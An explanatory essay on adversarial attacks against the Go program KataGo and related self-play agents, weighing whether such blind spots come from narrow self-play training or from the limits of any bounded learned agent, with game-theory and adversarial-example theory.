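# Whether blind spots in game-playing AI come from narrow self-play or affect any bounded learned agent

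## Self-play, exploitability and the disputed Go result

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and Go programs have since become far stronger than the best human players. Most of the strong programs learn by self-play, which means they improve by playing against copies of themselves. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in almost every game. The opponent is a poor Go player, but it wins by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

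A blind spot is a class of positions that an agent misjudges so badly that a much weaker player can win by reaching them. KataGo's author and many other Go programmers and players have confirmed that KataGo has one, but its cause is disputed. One explanation is that self-play rarely reaches those positions. A rival explanation is that every learned agent with finite memory and computing time has such blind spots, however it is trained. Others suspect that the network learned a faulty rule for judging certain groups of stones. The answer affects what to expect from superhuman systems with much broader training, such as future language models.

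### How KataGo plays and learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player scores the points they occupy or surround, White gets a fixed bonus for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

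KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network takes in a board position and has two main outputs, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes. Its policy head gives each legal move a probability of being good, and its value head estimates who will win. The search then builds a tree of future positions, adding one position at a time. At each fork it goes down the continuation *c* with the highest score on this formula:

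$$V(c) + 1.1 \, P(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average estimated result of the positions already examined beyond *c*, *P(c)* is the probability the policy head gives *c*, and *N(c)* is the number of times the search has already gone through *c*. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions a program examines before each move.

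Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it depends on the network for guidance. If the value head badly misjudges some type of position and the policy head gives the saving move a low probability, the search will mostly explore other moves and may need an enormous number of visits before it exposes the error.

Training starts from random play and uses no human games. After each self-play game, the training process pushes the policy head towards the moves on which the search spent its visits, and the value head towards the actual winner. A better network makes the search better, and a better search supplies better targets for the network. Formally, the process minimises the sum, over all training positions, of

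$$-1.5 \log q - \sum_{m} s(m) \log p(m)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *q* is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result of the game, *s(m)* is roughly the share of the search's visits that went to move *m*, and *p(m)* is the probability that the policy head gave to that move. The training positions come from a moving window of recent self-play games. A position that never arises in those games contributes nothing to the sum, and one that arose only long ago has dropped out of it. In both cases the network's judgement rests on whatever carries over from other positions.

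Wu tried to make the self-play games more varied. He added random noise to the policy at the start of each full search, so that KataGo would sometimes try moves it rated poorly, and he varied the rules and board size. He also gave the network some hand-coded Go knowledge, including markers for stones with one, two or three liberties. His main run lasted 19 days and produced about 4.2 million games.

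### What exploitability measures

Game theory has a standard way to say how far a fixed policy (the rule by which an agent picks its moves) falls short of being unbeatable. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play secures a certain average result against any opponent. This is the value of the game, *v\**. The exploitability of a policy *π* is the amount by which it falls below that value when it meets the opponent *σ* that is worst for it:

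$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, gaining an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a game. An opponent who always plays rock loses an average of 0.1 points (0.2 − 0.3), and one who always plays scissors loses 0.2 (0.3 − 0.5). Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.3.

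A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has zero exploitability. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. But this strategy is not especially good at winning, since it only ties on average against someone who always plays rock.

Nobody can compute exact exploitability in Go, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10^170 positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent against the frozen agent and measuring how much the opponent wins. Its winnings are a lower bound on the true exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

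We would learn little about a Go program even from its exact exploitability. White's bonus includes a half-point, so there are normally no draws and perfect play wins for one of the two colours. A program that plays that colour and always makes the same move in the same position either beats every possible opponent or loses to some line of play, so its exploitability is either zero or the maximum. Timbers and colleagues point out that in chess, a strong agent that loses to one very clever line is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns. The difference is how hard the winning line is to find, which they suggest measuring by how much training an attacker needs.

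Their own results show that finding an exploit depends heavily on the attacker. In Go, they found an effective exploit against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, at every level of search they tried, though the attacker took longer to learn it when the victim searched more. In chess, their method beat a victim from an early stage of training but failed against later ones. They attributed the failure to a lack of training signal, because an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the victim has no blind spot.

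There were decent reasons to expect self-play to leave few weaknesses. Some idealised forms provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies that beat one another in turn, as in rock-paper-scissors, but Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go contain fewer of these cycles as skill rises. If so, an opponent that beats a superhuman program ought to be very good at Go.

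### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that broke this expectation. The victim, meaning the agent under attack, was a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary, meaning the agent trained to beat it, could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights. During play it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

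The adversary trained much as KataGo does, with two changes. It played against the victim instead of itself, and when its search reached the victim's turn, it sampled the move from the victim's policy network. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo without search, then stronger ones as it learned to win. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40.

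The first exploit had little to do with skill at Go. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, the scattered stones kept KataGo's territory from counting, so the adversary won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recall in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted whether it was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that KataGo had won. The exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in Go also depended on computer scoring. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and had settings for. That is true, but it hardly shows a flaw in KataGo's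 understanding of the game.

The next experiments greatly weakened the objection. The researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched version and found a different exploit, the cyclic attack, which does not depend on any quirk of scoring.

In a cyclic attack, the adversary first makes a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and the adversary began its encirclement around move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that the team's Go expert judged someone with a few months' experience might find. In most of the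 games that KataGo loses this way, its estimate stays above 99% for nearly the whole game, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo making 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits, so this setting is comfortably superhuman. Their estimate assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to another, which seems safe enough for ordinary opponents but is plainly untrue of the adversary. More search by KataGo lowers the adversary's win rate but doesn't remove the problem.

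The adversary loses to amateurs. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. On KGS, a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. However, in these games the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have changed much, because their adversaries transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary, so the loop that was supposed to fade with skill still exists.

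### Other programs and human attackers

The researchers also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, even though it was playing a different program.

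Much better evidence that the weakness is shared comes from games played by Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team. He studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The team's web page *Human games* lists his results. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo built by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available on the server at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but still finished behind on points. He then beat the same bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

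The adversary won few games against Leela Zero, while Pelrine won most of his, which suggests that the adversary failed largely because it executed the attack poorly. It had learned the attack in a form fitted to KataGo, but a human who understood the idea could adapt it.

### Three claims that run together

People who argue about this result often conflate three claims that rest on different evidence: that gaps exist, that finding them takes little compute, and that a weak player can use them.

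Nobody disputed that gaps exist. Wang and colleagues grant this before reporting any experiment: "We know the victim must have weak spots", because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. This would be true even if nobody had ever beaten KataGo. The claim is also modest, because a program that occasionally turns a won position into a narrow loss against perfect play has a gap in this sense, even if no human ever exploits it.

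Whether finding a gap takes little compute depends on the comparison. Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre processor. KataGo had taken at least 15,881, which is where the figure of 14% comes from. Most of the adversary's compute went on the victim's deep searches late in training, and the adversary needed less than 2% as many games as KataGo had played. An adversary checkpoint trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. However, the attackers had KataGo's whole published training history to practise on, which the 14% leaves out. Six years of single-processor time is also not cheap for most people, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which proposes a method that needs no such training, describes the tree search behind such attacks as computationally demanding.

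Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Crude scripted attacks, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board, did not work well against KataGo once it searched even four positions per move. The weakness was probably easy to find through a directed search with access to KataGo, but hard to find through ordinary play.

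People tend to overstate the surprising claim that weak players can beat KataGo. The adversary is weak at Go in general, but it chooses its moves using search and constant access to the network it is attacking. Pelrine had neither, but the Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. His games show that someone far weaker than KataGo can learn the attack and win reliably, but not that a novice could. Even this is much more than the existence of gaps would lead one to expect, because an imperfect program might have had only weaknesses that take superhuman precision to exploit.

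### Why the gap survived training

We therefore need to explain why this particular weakness survived self-play, not just why KataGo is imperfect. KataGo played tens of millions of games against an opponent of its own strength, with noise added to turn up unexpected moves. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found and removed any easily discovered exploit. A person can learn this one from game records, and it loses KataGo the whole game whenever it comes up, so it seems like something self-play should have caught.

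The researchers first suspected the training games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the passing exploit led to games very unlike those KataGo had trained on. They add that networks can judge such positions well, since the adversary's network predicted the final scores almost exactly, while KataGo's was off by hundreds of points. Timbers and colleagues guess that their AlphaZero copy had encountered similar boards only at the very start of training and had since forgotten what they led to. Ring-shaped groups fit these explanations because they are very uncommon in normal play.

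But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because strong programs handle plenty of rare positions well. David Wu has suggested that the network may count a ring's liberties more than once. If so, the problem lies partly in what the network learned, not only in which positions it saw. Two teams had found different exploits in two different programs, which Gleave and colleagues take as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is "intrinsically vulnerable". That phrase leaves open whether the fault lies in self-play, in the kind of network, or in any agent that has to learn a game too large to master. In their paper, the researchers were more cautious and acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

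The history of Go programs before this attack does not settle the question either. Bots had long misread ladders, a basic capturing sequence that runs diagonally across the board, and had sometimes missed that a very large group was about to die. In KataGo, Wu handled both problems by computing the answer separately and feeding it to the network, and he added some difficult openings to the training games. Each fix targeted a known weakness. Someone who blames self-play can attribute these weaknesses to positions that the training games failed to cover, and expect better coverage to leave fewer of them. Someone who thinks that all bounded agents have such gaps will expect more to keep appearing, and can cite the new attacks on later defences described on the project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. If the network has learned a faulty rule, the number of training games matters less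 than whether they force it to learn a different one.

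## The view that self-play on narrow data is to blame

When KataGo plays itself, the same network chooses the moves for both sides, so positions it avoids almost never arise, and neither side pursues a plan it rates as hopeless. People who blame self-play for the cyclic attack argue that this leaves the training data too narrow. They also argue that a program trained against its own latest version will not reliably become unbeatable, however much data the training produces.

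### How little a rare position counts

KataGo's training minimises the average error over positions from recent self-play games, so a type of position counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one side captures a ring in one self-play game in ten million. Suppose also that KataGo misjudges half the positions in that game, giving the eventual winner a 1% chance. The value part of the training loss, −1.5 log *q*, is then about 6.9 for each misjudged position. If all games are equally long, rings add this much to the average loss:

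$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times 6.9 \approx 0.00000035$$

Suppose the network improves slightly on ordinary positions, giving the actual winner a 70.1% chance instead of 70%. This lowers the average loss by about 0.002, roughly 6,000 times as much as evaluating rings perfectly would. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, so almost all of the adjustment goes toward ordinary positions.

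An adversary, however, can bring about a ring in every game, rather than one in ten million. The same error in the same network then adds about 3.5 to the average loss.

The moving window of training games makes the problem worse, because a window of a million games would contain no captured ring about 90% of the time.

Self-play can also reinforce the mistake. If both sides judge a ring to be safe, neither spends moves on attacking it, so the ring survives and its owner usually wins. The value head then learns, correctly, that rings are safe in games between two copies of KataGo. To learn otherwise, it needs a game in which one side completes the encirclement even though each move looks pointless. The random noise in KataGo's self-play can produce one odd move but is unlikely to produce a long series. Even if each necessary move had a one-in-ten chance, ten in a row would occur only once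 in ten billion attempts. This explains much of why self-play missed the attack.

The coverage argument also gained some support when KataGo's developer added the missing positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games since December 2022 have started from hand-written cyclic positions, which is 8,000 times the rate in the example above. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but not against new cyclic attacks.

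### Learning against the latest opponent

Even plentiful data may not help if it comes from the wrong opponent. In fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, two players repeat a game, and each plays the best response to the average of the other's past play. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that it is called fictitious because each player acts as if the opponent's strategy were fixed, although the opponent is adapting too. In the simplest kind of self-play, each player instead responds to the opponent's latest policy.

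The table below shows both procedures in rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock. The players always make the same choices, so one column of moves covers both players. When two moves are equally good against the average, the players switch to the one they did not just play.

| Round | Response to latest move | Exploitability of latest move | Fictitious play | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of average |
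|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 1 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 30 | Scissors | 1 | Paper | 10, 11, 9 | 0.03 |

In rock-paper-scissors, players who respond to the latest move cycle forever, and each new policy is as exploitable as the last. Their average play approaches one-third for each move, but a program trained by self-play uses its latest policy, not that average. Smaller updates do not fix this either. In experiments in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), naive self-play with gradual updates circled the game's equilibrium without reaching it.

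Fictitious play works because playing the answer to a weakness dilutes the weakness. Suppose the best response to the current average is a move *a*, which gains *e* on average. The next round mixes a small share *s* of *a* into the average. Since *a* only ties against itself, its gain against the new average is

$$(1-s)\,e + s \times 0 = (1-s)\,e$$

So the exploitability shrinks while *a* remains the best response. Eventually another move becomes the best response, and the exploitability shrinks while that one remains best. A switch can raise the exploitability slightly, but *s* is one divided by the number of rounds, so these increases get smaller over time. When the players have different roles, the same reasoning applies to the sum of their exploitabilities, because whatever one best response wins from the other, the other loses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information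 Games* (2016) credits Robinson with the convergence result for two-player zero-sum games, and notes that a later version of the algorithm keeps similar guarantees when the best responses are only approximate.

Rock-paper-scissors is a poor model of Go, though. Its players move simultaneously, so any predictable choice can be beaten. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomise, and responding to the latest opponent might be good enough.

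*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows with a small counterexample that self-play doesn't always produce a policy that no opponent can beat. In a similar game, the first player goes left or right, and the second player then replies either well, which draws, or badly, which loses. If the first player always goes left, the second player learns the good reply there, but a policy that replies badly on the right still counts as a best response because the right never comes up. The first player then switches to the right and wins. The second player learns the good reply on the right, but has no reason to keep the one on the left and may lose it. The first player then goes back to the left, and the cycle repeats. At every stage, some opponent can beat the second player's policy.

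The thesis also attributes the failure in such games to the second player's policy, which is optimal against the current opponent but not in the positions that this opponent avoids. If each best response were optimal in every position, the process would be guaranteed to produce optimal play in a game like Go. The game-theoretic problem is therefore also a problem of coverage, so I think the case against self-play in Go depends entirely on the coverage argument.

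Fictitious play handles the left-right game because, once the first player has tried both sides, the average includes both, and any best response has to reply well on each. But in Go, averaging over past opponents helps only with positions that some past opponent reached. Practical versions of the method have the agent play randomly chosen older copies of itself, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as more robust than playing the latest copy alone. This guards against forgetting, but a collection of old KataGos contains no player that attacks rings. An exact best response would in theory find the attack, but in practice a learning algorithm has to find it, and *DiffFP* (2025) notes that learning can stall in local minima or because the network cannot express a good enough policy. Both problems can also occur in training without self-play.

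### Earlier attacks on self-play agents

Researchers had found similar failures before anyone attacked KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play for simple physical contests. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

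To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by fixing the runner's input to always show the adversary in a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it lost 78% of games against an ordinary blocker, far more than the normal runner did. The adversary was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

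Unfamiliar behaviour alone was usually not enough to beat these agents, although it is the obvious explanation for the runner's failure. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in the running and sumo contests, though they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. The random opponents also produced activity in the victims' networks that was almost as unusual as the activity the adversary produced. Someone who blames narrow training data can reply that training does little to correct the failures that exist outside that data, even if agents don't fail everywhere outside it, and that the adversary's training finds those failures. This seems right, but it leaves open why the agents failed in those places and not others.

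These robots had also trained against random old versions of their opponents, not just the latest ones, which is the standard practical remedy for cycling. Their weakness is evidence against the idea that training against old versions is enough. It counts less against the broader view that narrow self-play is to blame, because old versions of a normal blocker are all still trying to block.

The researchers then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. When the runner trained against only the adversary, it lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker, much like the second player in the left-right game. Including ordinary blockers in the training largely prevented this. A newly trained adversary still beat both retrained runners, but only by physically tripping them.

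The robots were not especially capable, so their failures might have come from general weakness. The AlphaZero copy that Timbers and colleagues attacked was much stronger. Wang and colleagues put the attacker's win rate at 90% when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. They estimate that the copy with this search played at least as well as a top-200 professional. Timbers and colleagues give an explanation close to the coverage argument. They say self-play agents have seen only "a particular distribution of play", and an opponent can take them outside it with legal moves.

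### Whether the common factor is self-play

Some researchers in multi-agent learning consider it textbook material that naive self-play fails to produce unexploitable policies. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) says it is easy to show that naive self-play "can produce catastrophic results". These researchers are right about the theory, but the theory doesn't predict how bad the failure will be.

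The cyclic attack works on several Go programs, so Tseng and colleagues look for a cause that the programs share. They replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, and the attack still worked. In their introduction, they call self-play "a likely remaining candidate" and suggest that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration.

Besides self-play, these programs share deep neural networks and tree search, and either of those could also explain the pattern. Search during play is the easiest to rule out, because the cyclic adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo did not search. Search could still contribute during training, where it supplies the targets from which the network learns.

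Deep learning is much harder to rule out. The transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment changed the type of network but kept both self-play and deep learning. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge this later in their paper and attribute the shared weakness to "either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally", which is the better-supported conclusion.

They also mention a network from another group, part convolutional and part transformer, that learned by imitating recorded games instead of playing itself. It too was vulnerable on a set of cyclic positions, which suggests that an agent can acquire the weakness without self-play. This is still compatible with the coverage argument, because recorded games also contain few rings, but it counts against blaming the choice of opponent.

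Evidence also suggests that exploitability varies among agents that all learn by self-play. Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they trained the value head. One learned from the final result of each game, and the other from the program's own estimate 25 moves later. An attacker trained without a gradual increase in the victim's search won about 20% of games against the first version and 40% against the second, even though the second won about three-quarters of the games between the two. Self-play may have made both versions exploitable, but the difference between them has another cause.

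### What the view predicts

One test would be to keep the network and the search the same and change only the opponents used in training. If self-play is to blame, training against sufficiently varied opponents or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium should remove the gaps. Tseng and colleagues suggest two candidates for Go. One is PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which keeps a pool of policies, trains a new policy to beat a mixture of them, adds it to the pool and repeats. The other is DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium and has played the board game Stratego. They think such methods might automatically discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train the agent to withstand them.

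PSRO would take a lot of compute, because each addition to the pool requires something like the search that found the cyclic attack, which took 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. Twenty such additions would take nearly three times as much compute as training KataGo did. If the method failed after twenty additions, a defender of the view could say that it needed more. To be useful, the prediction must therefore include a rate, with new exploits becoming steadily rarer or taking steadily more compute to find as the pool grows.

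The view also predicts that agents trained on broad data should lack these gaps, because their data come from many people with different aims and habits rather than from copies of one player. But broad data have rare cases too, and the arithmetic above applies to any training method that minimises an average. For the prediction to hold, the data must include the cases an attacker would choose, or enough similar ones for the network to work out the rest. Human Go players seem to need very few examples, since amateurs easily learn to deal with rings even though rings are uncommon in their games too.

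## The view that every bounded learned agent keeps exploitable gaps

More varied training won't remove the gaps if they come from the limits of the agent itself. A bounded agent, such as KataGo, a person or a language model, has finite memory and finite computing time for each decision. It meets only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face and has to generalise to the rest. This view holds that some of its generalisations will always be wrong, that self-play affects only which ones, and that an opponent who looks hard enough will find them.

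Arguments for this view range from simple counting to theorems about high-dimensional geometry, but most prove something much weaker. The best argument is the informal one that similar failures keep appearing in very different systems.

### Too many positions to store

A 19-by-19 Go board has about 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions. A network with 100 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^9 bits. Recording which player wins from a position takes one bit, so the network can't store an independent answer for every position. Each bit would have to cover about 10^161 positions.

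Perfect play in Go doesn't require a stored answer for every position. The winner in every position follows from the rules, which fit on a page, and a short program could in principle find the winner by trying every continuation. Perfect play therefore has a short description, but the program would take far too long to run. Some games, such as the counter-taking game Nim, have a rule for perfect play that is both short and fast. Nobody has found one for Go, but the number of positions doesn't prove that none exists.

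Counting explains why a single mistake can affect many related positions. A network that has learned a wrong rule about rings misjudges an enormous number of positions, whereas one wrong entry in a lookup table affects only one. An attacker therefore has many ways to reach the network's mistake. But counting gives no reason to think that any particular rule is wrong.

### Ever larger boards

Limits on computing time are a more promising basis for the view. Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size, so its results concern generalised Go, played on boards of any size. They also depend on the ko rule, which stops players from repeating positions forever. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which forbid only an immediate return to the previous position. This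 makes judging who wins a position as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably require exponential time, so no program can judge every position on every board in time that grows only as a fixed power of the board's width.

Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position, so the legal moves can depend on the whole history of the game. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) places this version in exponential space, a class at least as hard, when the input includes a compressed record of the game so far.

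Neither result proves anything about the 19-by-19 board. That board has a fixed number of positions, so the answer to any question about it could be looked up in one step in a large enough table. The theorems describe what happens as boards grow without limit, and don't give the size at which the difficulty begins. The proofs also rely on artificial positions that encode other problems in arrangements of stones, and these may need boards much larger than 19 by 19.

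Ladders show how little a hardness result can mean at ordinary board sizes. Crâşmaru and Tromp proved in 2000 that deciding who wins a ladder is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that researchers believe have no fast general solution. Yet KataGo's separate ladder routine copes with ladders on a normal board.

Even on large boards, Robson's theorem is about judging arbitrary positions, while a player only has to handle the ones that can arise when it chooses its own moves. Choosing a good move might also be easier than working out who is winning. If a fast perfect player existed, we could find the winner of a position by letting it play both sides, but the game might last exponentially many moves. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out a fast perfect player, though most complexity theorists would expect that there isn't one.

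The bigger problem for this argument is that the right answer for rings does not take too long to compute, so this cannot be why KataGo failed. Counting the liberties of a group takes one pass over the board, and near-beginners might have found the moves that would have saved KataGo's ring.

### Errors near almost every point

Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and several theorems suggest that classifiers can't avoid them.

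*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial task in 500 dimensions. A network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A directed search still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

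They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a fraction *μ* of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives at most 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the maximum distance. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a compact patch of errors is near most points.

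This resembles KataGo, which is excellent on average but fails badly when an opponent searches for its mistakes. But the bound applies only if the classifier makes some mistakes, and one of the networks in the same paper made none. Its structure suited the task, because its boundary between the spheres was always an ellipsoid. After the full training, all 500 axes of that ellipsoid were within the correct range, so the network had no adversarial examples. When the same network was trained on only a million points, 325 of the axes were outside that range, even though the estimated error rate was about one in 10^20.

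A finite network can therefore learn a task perfectly, which refutes the view in its most general form. The spheres task has a very simple rule, so a defender can restrict the claim to tasks as complicated as Go. But whether the network kept gaps depended on its structure and how much data it saw, as we would expect from the rival explanations.

In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss continued to fall, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. So training that minimises an average can introduce gaps the agent didn't have before. This is the same weakness as in the coverage argument, but here it arises without self-play.

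A related theorem covers even classifiers that make no mistakes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that the classifier must label every point and that each class is spread out over the space. Take a class whose label covers at most half of a sphere in *n* dimensions. A random member of that class is either misclassified or within distance *ε* of a point with a different label, with probability at least

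$$1 - V \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

*V* measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 when the class is spread evenly over the sphere. With 500 dimensions and *ε* = 0.2, the guaranteed probability for an evenly spread class is above 99.99%. It drops to about 71% if the class's peak density is 10,000 times that of an evenly spread class, and at 100,000 times there is no guarantee.

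Real images are highly concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged handwritten digits with small colour photographs that had slightly fewer dimensions, and the photograph classifier was far easier to fool. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions, and that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a small change. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that natural images might all sit far from any boundary, in which case arguments of this kind don't explain why small changes fool classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't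 explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

The theorem is even harder to apply to Go. In an image, a change too small to see shouldn't alter the label, but in Go a single stone often changes who is winning, so an agent that evaluates two nearby positions differently usually isn't making a mistake. The attacker also has to reach a position through legal moves while the victim replies. However, the attacker has more than a hundred moves to work with and doesn't have to keep the changes small.

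### Smoothness and network size

Another theorem concerns network size, so it is more relevant to an agent with limited memory. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a small *L* can't have adversarial examples of the usual kind, because a tiny change in the input can't change the output much.

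Suppose the training set has *n* examples in *d* dimensions and the model has *p* parameters. Let *σ*² be the variance of the random noise in the labels, and let *ε* be the amount by which the model's training error falls below that noise. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

$$L \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A million parameters are roughly enough to fit a million examples in 100 dimensions. But if *ε*/*σ* is about 1, a model of that size has an *L* of at least 10, and lowering *L* to 1 takes about 100 million parameters. Fitting data smoothly therefore takes about *d* times as many parameters as just fitting it, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

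The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that keeps a smooth function's output close to its average on nearly all inputs. A smooth function chosen in advance therefore has at most about an e^(−*nd*/*L*²) chance of matching all *n* random labels. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* noticeably different functions, so *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*² for one of them to be likely to match.

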